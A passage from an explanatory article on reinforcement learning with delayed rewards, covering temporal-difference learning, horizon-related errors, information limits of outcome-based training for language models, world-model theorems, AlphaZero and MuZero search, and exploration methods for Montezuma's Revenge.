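| 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An agent could instead wait for the final outcome and move the value of every state it had visited towards that outcome. All five values would then be 0.5 after one run and 0.75 after two, which is much faster. But final outcomes depend on luck. Suppose the prize appears only nine times in ten, and an agent that knows the chain well enters it for the first time from a new state, X, on a run with no prize. Learning from the outcome moves X's value towards 0, even though X usually leads to the prize. Temporal-difference learning moves X's value towards that of A, which is already about 0.9 because it averages over many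 earlier runs.

An agent that learns only from the outcome reinforces everything it did in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. Developers often train language models this way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for these models, notes that spreading one final score over more decisions changes more of them without identifying which ones mattered. It cites a study in which agents with such sparse feedback ended up repeating the same safe behaviour.

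An n-step update falls between the two methods and counts the next n rewards before relying on an estimate. With n = 5, the reward in the example reaches A on the first run.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

Temporal-difference learning bases each estimate on the next one, so errors can accumulate. Suppose the reward is 1 and every update adds 0.01 of error to the value it copies. Over five steps, the estimate at the start is 0.05 too high, which hardly matters. Over 500 steps, it is 5 too high. If each update spans 64 steps and adds the same error, only eight updates separate the start from the reward, and the estimate is 0.08 too high.

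*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without exploring. The simulated robots had to move a set of cubes, solve button puzzles of two sizes, and walk through a giant maze. The researchers recorded up to a billion steps for each task, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest one, which had eight cubes. Making the network 35 times larger did not solve the problem, although the same methods could manage versions with fewer objects.

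To find out why, Park and colleagues built a combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 positions. The recorded data covered both actions at every position, so the agent only had to estimate values, without exploring. They compared a one-step version of DQN with a 64-step version. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its value estimates contained large errors.

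Methods that shortened the horizon did much better on the robot tasks. Even n-step updates helped, and the best results came from a method called SHARSA, which also shortens the policy's horizon. This complicates the bitter lesson, because a thousand times more data was not enough until researchers changed the algorithm, though the change was general and used no knowledge of cubes or mazes. The experiments left out methods that learn a world model, so they don't show whether long horizons hurt those methods as much.

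A theorem from five years earlier seems to point the other way. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to the horizon. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). If the total reward in an attempt is at most 1, and the task has a fixed, finite number of states and actions, the number of attempts needs to grow only with powers of the logarithm of the horizon. By their formula, a horizon of 10,000 steps needs at most eight times as many attempts as a horizon of 100, whereas Jiang and Agarwal expected about 100 times as many.

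Their algorithm stores the result of each action it takes in a state. To judge a new policy, it joins these stored steps into an imaginary attempt, returning to the real environment only when it runs out of suitable steps. It can therefore avoid repeatedly backing up values, which Park and colleagues later blamed for poor results on long tasks.

The theorem is less encouraging than its title suggests, because it counts attempts, and a longer attempt still takes more steps. The bound also grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by more than 30. A longer combination lock has more states as well as a longer horizon. The algorithm also has to consider an astronomically large number of policies. In the theorem, then, the difficulty comes from the number of situations an agent must tell apart, and real tasks have a great many.

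### One bit per attempt

A result that is simply pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. If an agent passes with probability p, the average information in a result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit when p is ½, about 0.08 when p is 1/100, and about 0.00002 for random play on the silent lock. The lock's combination contains 20 bits, and 20 divided by 0.00002 is a million, roughly the number of tries that random play needs.

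Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, applied this reasoning to language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every token, or fragment of a word. Ord estimated that each correction provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its answer was right gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. The amount keeps falling as tasks get longer, and an agent that learned only from the success or failure of month-long projects would get one bit a month.

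Ord warned against reading too much into these ceilings. A model may not absorb all the information in a text, partial credit could provide more than one bit, and whether an attempt succeeded is more useful to know than the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guessed that the drawback of reinforcement learning would be narrower models, very good at the tasks developers chose to train but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from training on a wide range of text.

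Experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning gives a language model little information, but they also show that a little information can have a large effect. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the original network and trained only a small add-on with about three million adjustable numbers, and this worked as well as training the whole network.

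In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to change only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a model with over seven billion. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. In a second set-up, with harder training problems, the model scored 88% on that test before training and gained less than four points, but its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40% to 50%. Because 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, the training must have drawn out ability that the model already had. Morris and colleagues noted that this family of models may have seen similar problems before.

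*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord's argument, argues that most of the information in a text is irrelevant to succeeding at a given task and so acts as noise, while the single bit from a reward is directly about success. A few such bits are enough if the model can almost do the task already, but the essay accepts that they are too few to teach a language from nothing. On this account, the shortage of bits hardly matters for a pre-trained model but matters a great deal for one learning from scratch, which has to learn everything from reward. That would help explain why early game-playing agents needed so much practice.

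The one-bit limit applies only to the reward, however. An agent also sees what its actions do. It can find the 20-bit combination of the lock with a display within 21 attempts, because it learns something from the position after each press. A learner that builds a world model can use all of these observations, including those from failed attempts, so the argument is much stronger against learning from a final score alone than against learning from experience.

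The argument's implications for the cost of future training are less clear. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning typically gives the same gain as 100 times more computation at the time of use. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

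### Whether capable agents must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must learn what its actions do. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules never change. The agent sees the state completely and can get from any state to any other. It follows a fixed policy without randomness, and people can give it goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its allowed failure rate.

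From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the probability is one half and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model its policy must contain.

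The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the corridor is slippery and a step to the right from a certain square succeeds 70% of the time. The outsider lets the agent choose between two goals. If it first steps left, it must then succeed on at most k of its next ten tries at the slippery step. If it first steps right, it must succeed on more than k. A perfect agent steps right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more, so the outsider can infer that the chance of success is about 0.7. By repeating this for every state and action, the outsider recovers the rules of the whole environment.

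Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions did not hold, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

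They concluded that there is no model-free path to general agents. Under the theorem, an agent can be general without a separate world model, but its policy must then contain the same information in some other form. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The agent may also lack information about rare events, because a policy can do nearly as well as possible without it.

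Several results from 2026 relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that decided every bet by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, but its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences.

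Cifuentes pointed out that his extension to environments the agent cannot fully see holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the agent places its bet, wanders at random, and may reach the goal without ever knowing. The result depends on defining goals by hidden states and setting no deadline, and Cifuentes thought rewarding speed might make the result false. If goals referred only to what the agent can see, the agent might not need to know the hidden world at all.

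Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a related result that requires only good average performance on a set of prediction tasks. This is closer to what a benchmark measures than a guarantee for every goal would be. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) compares the world-model theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, which showed that an agent that can cope with many changes to its environment must have learned roughly what causes what. Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, and an agent outside a laboratory has to do both.

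All of these theorems infer knowledge from competence. If a trained network reliably reaches a wide range of distant goals, they give reason to expect that its policy contains a model of its surroundings. They provide no evidence about whether or when training will produce such a network. Their conditions are also hard to check outside small environments. Nobody knows the best possible success rate for running a company or repairing a large program, so an agent's δ can't be calculated for such tasks, and the rules of the world do change. The theorems treat the policy as a black box, so they cannot distinguish a network that compares possible futures from one that has learned the right responses in training.

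## Planning in board games learned by self-play

DeepMind's programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) combine a search that compares possible futures with a network that learned good responses in training. Researchers can switch off the search and see how well the network plays alone, which directly measures how much planning a network can absorb.

The first of them, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo had learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already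 Obsolete*. It then beat the 2016 program 100–0, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi later in 2017. In 2019 MuZero reached the same level with a learned world model.

### One turn of the loop

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (its policy) and an estimate of the final result (its value function). Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the evaluation in the running average for each move that led there.

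At each branch, the search follows the move with the highest score. In MuZero's version, which resembles AlphaZero's, the score is almost exactly

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability the network gave it. The search has tried this move n times and all the moves in the position N times in total. Q raises the score of moves that have turned out well, while the rest of the formula raises the score of moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. Here is an invented example after 100 simulations.

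| Move | Network's probability (P) | Tries (n) | Average value (Q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B | 30% | 25 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network favoured A. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in training, and by the end it might have tried A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times. It picks its move in proportion to these counts, so it has a 70% chance of playing B.

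When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the search's. A further small term discourages large weights. If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, the first term is 0.64. The second is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities moved from 60, 30 and 10% to the search's 25, 70 and 5%.

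The next time a similar position arises, the network favors B immediately, so the search can use its simulations to explore what follows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in MuZero, where search improves the training targets and training on them improves later searches.

### Training and results

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. They used 5,000 of Google's AI processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Each network then played 100 games against a leading program, with a minute for each move.

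| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs for four decades. This method chooses a move on the assumption that each side always plays its best reply, so one badly misjudged position can determine the choice. Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo tree search works better with neural networks because it averages over many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out.

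AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with three learned functions. The first turns recent positions into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The third predicts the policy and the value from a hidden state. Training runs the model five moves forward along a game MuZero has played and corrects its predictions of policy, value and reward. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, so it can leave out whatever doesn't affect the result.

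MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Its model was also accurate enough for much longer searches than those used in training. Searches in Go took about a tenth of a second during training, but with up to ten seconds per search, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the real rules.

### What the programmers supplied

The programmers supplied less with each system, though they never removed the search.

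| Built-in part | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-designed features of a position | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symmetries of the Go board | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules inside the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Learned |
| List of legal moves in the current position | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoding of the board and moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
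| Convolutional layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every position into eight training examples. AlphaZero stopped doing this because pawns in chess and shogi move in only one direction. Silver and colleagues also listed some smaller aids. They set how much AlphaZero explored according to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and they declared very long games of chess and shogi drawn.

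Removing one kind of help sometimes required more of another. MuZero's chess network received the last 100 positions as input, compared with eight for AlphaZero, because a network that isn't given the rules needs the longer history to predict draws.

Marcus denied that these programs were blank slates, pointing to their built-in parts and the decisions behind them. Someone who understood both games had to decide that the symmetries belonged in Go but not in chess. The AlphaGo Zero team included a European Go champion, and ten of its seventeen authors had worked on the original AlphaGo. Marcus also doubted that a network trained on one board size could play on another without retraining, as a person can.

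However, none of this knowledge was about how to play well. Nobody told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a pawn or that an exposed king is in danger. It discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. The details of the encoding did not matter much. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

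AlphaZero is strong evidence that a program doesn't need to be given knowledge of strategy, so the reply succeeds on that point. But the programmers gave even MuZero a complete procedure for planning, so Marcus's objection still holds on the question of whether a machine can learn to plan from scratch.

### Why self-play makes delayed reward easier

A game of chess gives no reward until it ends, often after dozens of moves. Self-play makes this delay much easier to handle than the same delay in other settings.

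A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every time and learn almost nothing from the results. In self-play the opponent is as good as the learner, so each side wins about half of the decisive games, which makes the results as informative as possible. The opponent also improves exactly as fast as the learner, so no one has to design a series of harder tasks. Every game ends with a result, even between two programs that move at random, so the learner always gets feedback, unlike in the combination lock example.

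Training also moves the estimated value of every position directly towards the game's final result, so errors cannot accumulate from one step to the next. This marks down good moves in lost games, but the effect averages out over millions of games.

The network learns from the search as well as from the game's result. A game with 100 moves has one result but produces 100 sets of recommendations from the search, one for each position. These recommendations come from working out the consequences of moves, so the one-bit limit on learning from a final score does not apply to them. Much of what AlphaZero learned from a game was therefore available before the game ended.

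On Atari games, where it had no such opponent, MuZero used the same kind of search and set a record for the median score across 57 games, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, against about 4,750 for human testers. Search cannot lead an agent to a reward that is missing from the experience its model was trained on.

### Removing the search from MuZero

MuZero uses search in three ways. Search provides the training targets, chooses moves during training, which determines what the agent experiences, and chooses moves when the finished agent plays. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from each of these uses separately. Their eight tasks included Sokoban, Atari games, the control of simulated bodies, and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scaled scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full MuZero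 got 100.

When the agent searched only one step ahead, and only to compute training targets, the median score was 46.7. The table shows the effect of a full search in each role.

| Use of full search | Median of eight tasks | Sokoban | 9×9 Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Both | 90.3 | 88.1 | 55.5 |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100 | 100 | 100 |

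Planning therefore helped mainly during training. On a typical task, the trained agent lost only about a tenth of its score when it stopped searching. Go was an exception. Against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, MuZero won 72% of its games with search but only 40% when its network chose moves alone.

Searching just two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search improved results in both. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that many long games have a short effective horizon, and it is a reason to be cautious about treating success at Sokoban as evidence of such reasoning.

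Planning also helped little with unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of another type. Searching with the learned model improved their scores very slightly. Even with a perfect simulator, they scored far below agents trained on the new type of maze. The search depends on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, so the network's errors in a new maze cause errors in the search. When the researchers used a search that ignored the network's suggested moves and relied on its judgments of positions, the agents did much worse than with no search.

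This weakens one of the main arguments for built-in planning, which is that it lets an agent cope with situations it has not met. But the agents in these experiments trained on one task at a time. A network with much broader experience might judge new positions well enough for search to help more.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess with no search of its own. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating.

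The model earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299, perhaps partly because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. The network also had some help from search. When its top five moves all looked like certain wins, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The training data gave every forced win the same value, 100%, which did not teach the network to prefer mate in three moves to mate in five. Without Stockfish's help, it could switch from one winning plan to another and eventually draw or even lose, because it had no memory of its previous moves.

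This is a small but clear failure of patience. The network valued the distant win as highly as a quick one and could find a way to reach it, but did not keep to one route. A discount factor slightly below 1 would have made the quicker win more valuable.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and its open-source relative Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. The ratings below can be compared with one another but not with the rating against people.

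| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used to produce the training data | – | 2711 |

Search raised both self-taught programs' ratings by more than 400 points. A player with a lead that large can expect to take more than 90% of the score against the weaker player.

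Networks that play without search have improved since then. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, the network alone finds the only move that saves a draw, by recognising a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break down. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a later Leela network, BT4, which plays at grandmaster level using its policy alone. In a small test, it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Researchers have to inspect such a network to find out whether it looks ahead internally, because its playing strength doesn't show this.

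However, all of these networks acquired their skill with the help of search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from the evaluations of a chess engine that searches, and Leela's networks learned from games in which Leela searched. A network can thus learn much of what is found by planning and use it without planning again, but these networks do not show that one could learn the same things without search during training.

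The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish's lead fits poorly with a simple version of the bitter lesson, because Stockfish contains more human chess knowledge than Leela. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish as a classical search program with handcrafted evaluation and, more recently, a neural network. Because it now uses learning and searches on a huge scale, its success supports a mixture of methods more than a return to hand-written rules.

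### Why the results may not carry over

In board games, people have built a general planning procedure into a machine, and the machine has learned from it to play at a superhuman level without human examples. Two features of the games limit what this implies about other work.

First, the rules of board games are known and easy to simulate. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, more than 1,300 a second, and losing did no harm. MuZero's search did not use the rules, but its training still required a program that applied them correctly to millions of practice games. A robot or a business has no such simulator.

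The second is perfect information. Both players see the whole board, so the search knows exactly which position it starts from. A poker player can't see the others' cards, so must choose one action for many possible deals, and the best action also depends on what it reveals. Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that MuZero did not directly address such games. MuZero also assumed that a move in a given position always has the same effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that later researchers have extended the approach to environments with chance events and to more complicated actions.

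Marcus thought that success in games with two opposed players, perfect information, no chance and a limited set of distinct moves was good evidence about other games of the same kind, but weaker evidence the more a task differs from them. MuZero's Atari scores have since shown that the method works somewhat outside this class of games.

Perfect information also makes these games a weak test of patience. Apart from a few details such as repeated positions, everything a chess player needs is on the board, so a program, like the corridor robot, can choose each move without remembering why it made the last one. An agent that spends weeks on a project needs to remember why it took earlier steps, and it usually has no evenly matched opponent to practise against and no rules that determine whether it succeeded.

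## Learning delayed reward in video games

Most single-player video games lack the evenly matched opponent that makes delayed reward manageable in chess and Go. The agent instead faces a fixed series of obstacles and may play for a long time before it earns its first point. Much of the research on this problem has used games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, because they are varied and run fast on modern computers.

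In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned dozens of these games from the screen and the score alone. For each possible action, its network estimated the discounted reward that would follow, and the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* compares DQN with a professional games tester on a scale where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%:

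100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

DQN scored 1,327% in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and a well-timed move earns points within seconds. DQN scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides a small explorer through a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. The first reward is a key in the first room. To get it, the explorer has to:

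1. climb down a ladder in the middle of the room
2. jump onto a hanging rope
3. jump from the rope to a platform and climb down a second ladder
4. walk left and jump over a rolling skull
5. climb a third ladder and take the key.

The key is worth 100 points. The explorer must then go all the way back and open a door, which earns another 300. Falling off a platform or touching the skull is fatal.

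Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, treated the chance of getting the key as the product of five chances, one each for the three ladders, the rope and the skull. If each were one in ten, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. They reported that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

Even that rate is too low for ordinary learning methods. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a run of A3C, a standard method of the time, that scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. Agents usually choose an action once every four frames, so the run would have had about 50 million steps, enough for random play to find the key about 100 times. But a learning agent soon stops acting randomly, and a few successes among so many steps may hardly change its network.

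### Subgoals and novelty bonuses

One remedy is to reward the agent for intermediate steps. When the researchers who ran A3C added rewards for reaching hand-picked places, the average score rose to 400. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a two-level agent that reached about the same score. The upper level chose a target, such as a ladder or the key, and the lower level earned a reward for getting there. The key and the door are together worth 400 points, so even with this help the agents got through only one of 24 rooms.

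*Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) suggests that when rewards are sparse, dividing up the task well may matter more than using a sophisticated algorithm. The agent in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) partly learned to make this division itself. Two of the subgoals it learned in the first room, a ladder and the key, were in roughly the same places as subgoals that earlier researchers had chosen by hand. It also learned much faster than an ordinary network with memory, which needed more than 300 training periods to reach 400 points. However, its upper level used a discount factor of 0.999 and the ordinary network used 0.99, so some of its advantage may have come from giving late rewards more weight.

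A novelty bonus requires less knowledge of the game. The agent maximises

reward from the game + β × bonus for novelty

where β sets how much novelty counts. Random network distillation (RND) computes the bonus with two neural networks. One starts with random weights and never changes, so it turns every screen image into an arbitrary but fixed set of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the images the agent has seen. Its predictions are good for familiar images and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error can serve as the bonus. RND scored 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for a human tester.

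RND assumes only one thing about the game, that unfamiliar sights are worth seeking. Sutton would allow a bias this broad, and it suits a game whose designers put treasure in new rooms. It works less well where novelty doesn't lead to reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the standard example, an agent that stops exploring to watch static on a television because it can never predict the next image. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead, because its predictions of static can't improve.

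A novelty bonus can also vanish too soon. Carlson (2026) explains in *TopoExplore* that an agent may use up part of the bonus at the edge of the explored area, drift away, and never find its way back. The rooms beyond then stay unexplored, because the bonus depends only on what the agent currently sees.

Agent57 combined novelty bonuses with a choice of how far to look ahead. DeepMind (2020) reported that all earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had consistently failed to score in four of the 57 standard Atari games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Solaris and Skiing. Agent57 learned a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on novelty. A selector learned from recent scores which policy to use, so the agent could explore at first and concentrate on points later, or look further ahead in games with late rewards. It was the first agent to beat the human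 baseline in all 57 games.

Agent57 therefore learned part of its patience, but it chose from discount factors that DeepMind supplied. According to Carlson, agents of this type need tens of billions of frames of experience, and 20 billion frames is over ten years of Atari play. In Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57's successor, MEME, scored 9,429, only about 1,300 points more than the simpler method RND.

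### Returning to saved positions

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in *Go-Explore* (2019), deals with drift by saving the game. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each, and repeats four steps:

1. choose a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited and those with unvisited neighbours
2. return there directly by restoring the saved game
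3. explore from there with random actions
4. add any new places to the archive.

This is similar to how a directed explorer opens the combination lock that displays its position. The agent returns to the edge of what it has explored before trying anything new, so it does not have to repeat the difficult jumps by luck.

The archive needs a rule for deciding when two screens show the same place, since almost every frame differs slightly from the last. Ecoffet and colleagues grouped similar screens into cells. In the simpler version, a cell was a very small, coarse copy of the image. The other version defined cells using knowledge of the game, such as the explorer's room, position and number of keys. Using these few facts raised the average score in this game about 15-fold, from about 43,000 to more than 650,000.

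Go-Explore's search produces a fixed list of button presses, which works only if the game responds exactly the same way every time. To get a policy that copes with small variations, Ecoffet and colleagues used a method that Salimans and Chen had developed for learning from a human player's recorded game. Training begins just before the end of the recording, with the explorer one jump away from the key. When the agent succeeds often enough, the starting point moves back to the ladder, then to the skull, then to the rope, until the agent can play from the beginning.

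Salimans and Chen showed why starting an agent near the end helps in a task like the combination lock, where only one sequence of N actions earns a reward. As the starting point moves back one step at a time, the agent has only one new action to learn at each position, because it already knows the rest. Learning takes on the order of N steps at each of N positions, or N² in total, instead of 2ᴺ. When N is 20, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million.

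Salimans and Chen's agent learned to score 74,500 points from a single recording worth 71,500. It collected extra diamonds and made use of the key reappearing after a while, a feature they had not known about. But its skill was fragile. Its average score fell to 10,000 in a test called sticky actions, where the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

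Go-Explore needed no human recording because its own search found the routes. *First return, then explore* (2020), the later account of the system, notes that extra demonstrations take little effort to produce this way, so the agent could train on several at once.

Carlson has since added a bonus to Go-Explore for places on the border of an area that the agent has walked around but not entered. This version found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for ordinary Go-Explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, it usually entered enclosed rooms sooner, but the game has few of them and the score did not change.

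### GowU: searching with a population

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, removed the need for hand-designed cells. Their system, GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), was developed at Google Research. It also searches first and trains a policy afterwards, but it replaces the archive with a population of 128 copies of the game, in four groups of 32. Mhammedi and Cohan call each copy a particle. In Montezuma's Revenge, one round of the search goes as follows:

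1. Each particle picks a random action and mostly sticks to it for 5 to 15 steps, at most a second of play.
2. A particle that loses a life counts as dead. A particle that earns points stops at once, before anything can happen to it.
3. The surviving particle with the most points is the winner. Points are rare, so there are often ties, which go to the particle whose screen is the most unfamiliar according to RND.
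4. Each dead particle becomes a copy of the winner, while the other survivors continue from where they are.

After 10 to 20 rounds, every particle in the group becomes a copy of the group's winner. A group with fewer points than the best group restarts from the best group's position. If all the particles in a group die, each goes back one to three saved positions, which gives the group a chance to escape a spot where death is unavoidable.

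Mhammedi and Cohan used an imaginary maze to show why pruning and copying help so much. At every fork, one path leads towards the goal and the other into a trap. Inside the trap, each junction has six exits, four of them fatal. A single explorer who chooses at random gets past 20 forks about once in a million attempts.

Suppose instead that a large population explores the maze and that copies of randomly chosen survivors replace the dead. If a fraction x of the population is on the right path, half of them stay on it at the next fork, which is x/2 of the population. Everyone who was on the right path survives the step, along with a third of those already in traps. The new fraction on the right path is therefore

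(x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

The fraction of explorers on the right path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and levels off at about 1/4 however long the maze is. The method depends on wrong turns soon proving fatal, so it would have nothing to prune in a combination lock where a wrong press has no visible effect.

In 100 separate searches of Montezuma's Revenge, GowU found routes worth 98,249 points on average. Each search took about 11 hours and used 400 million frames, or 77 days of play. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked winners from the survivors at random instead of by novelty, the search never completed the first level.

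The search produces saved positions but no policy, so GowU uses backward training. Each training run took the best routes from ten searches and cut each into up to ten segments, each ending with a reward. A network practised all the segments at once, starting near the end of each. The starting point moved earlier whenever the network did at least as well as the route in 20% of recent attempts, and later when it did worse. To complete a segment, the network had to succeed 95% of the time from the beginning of the game.

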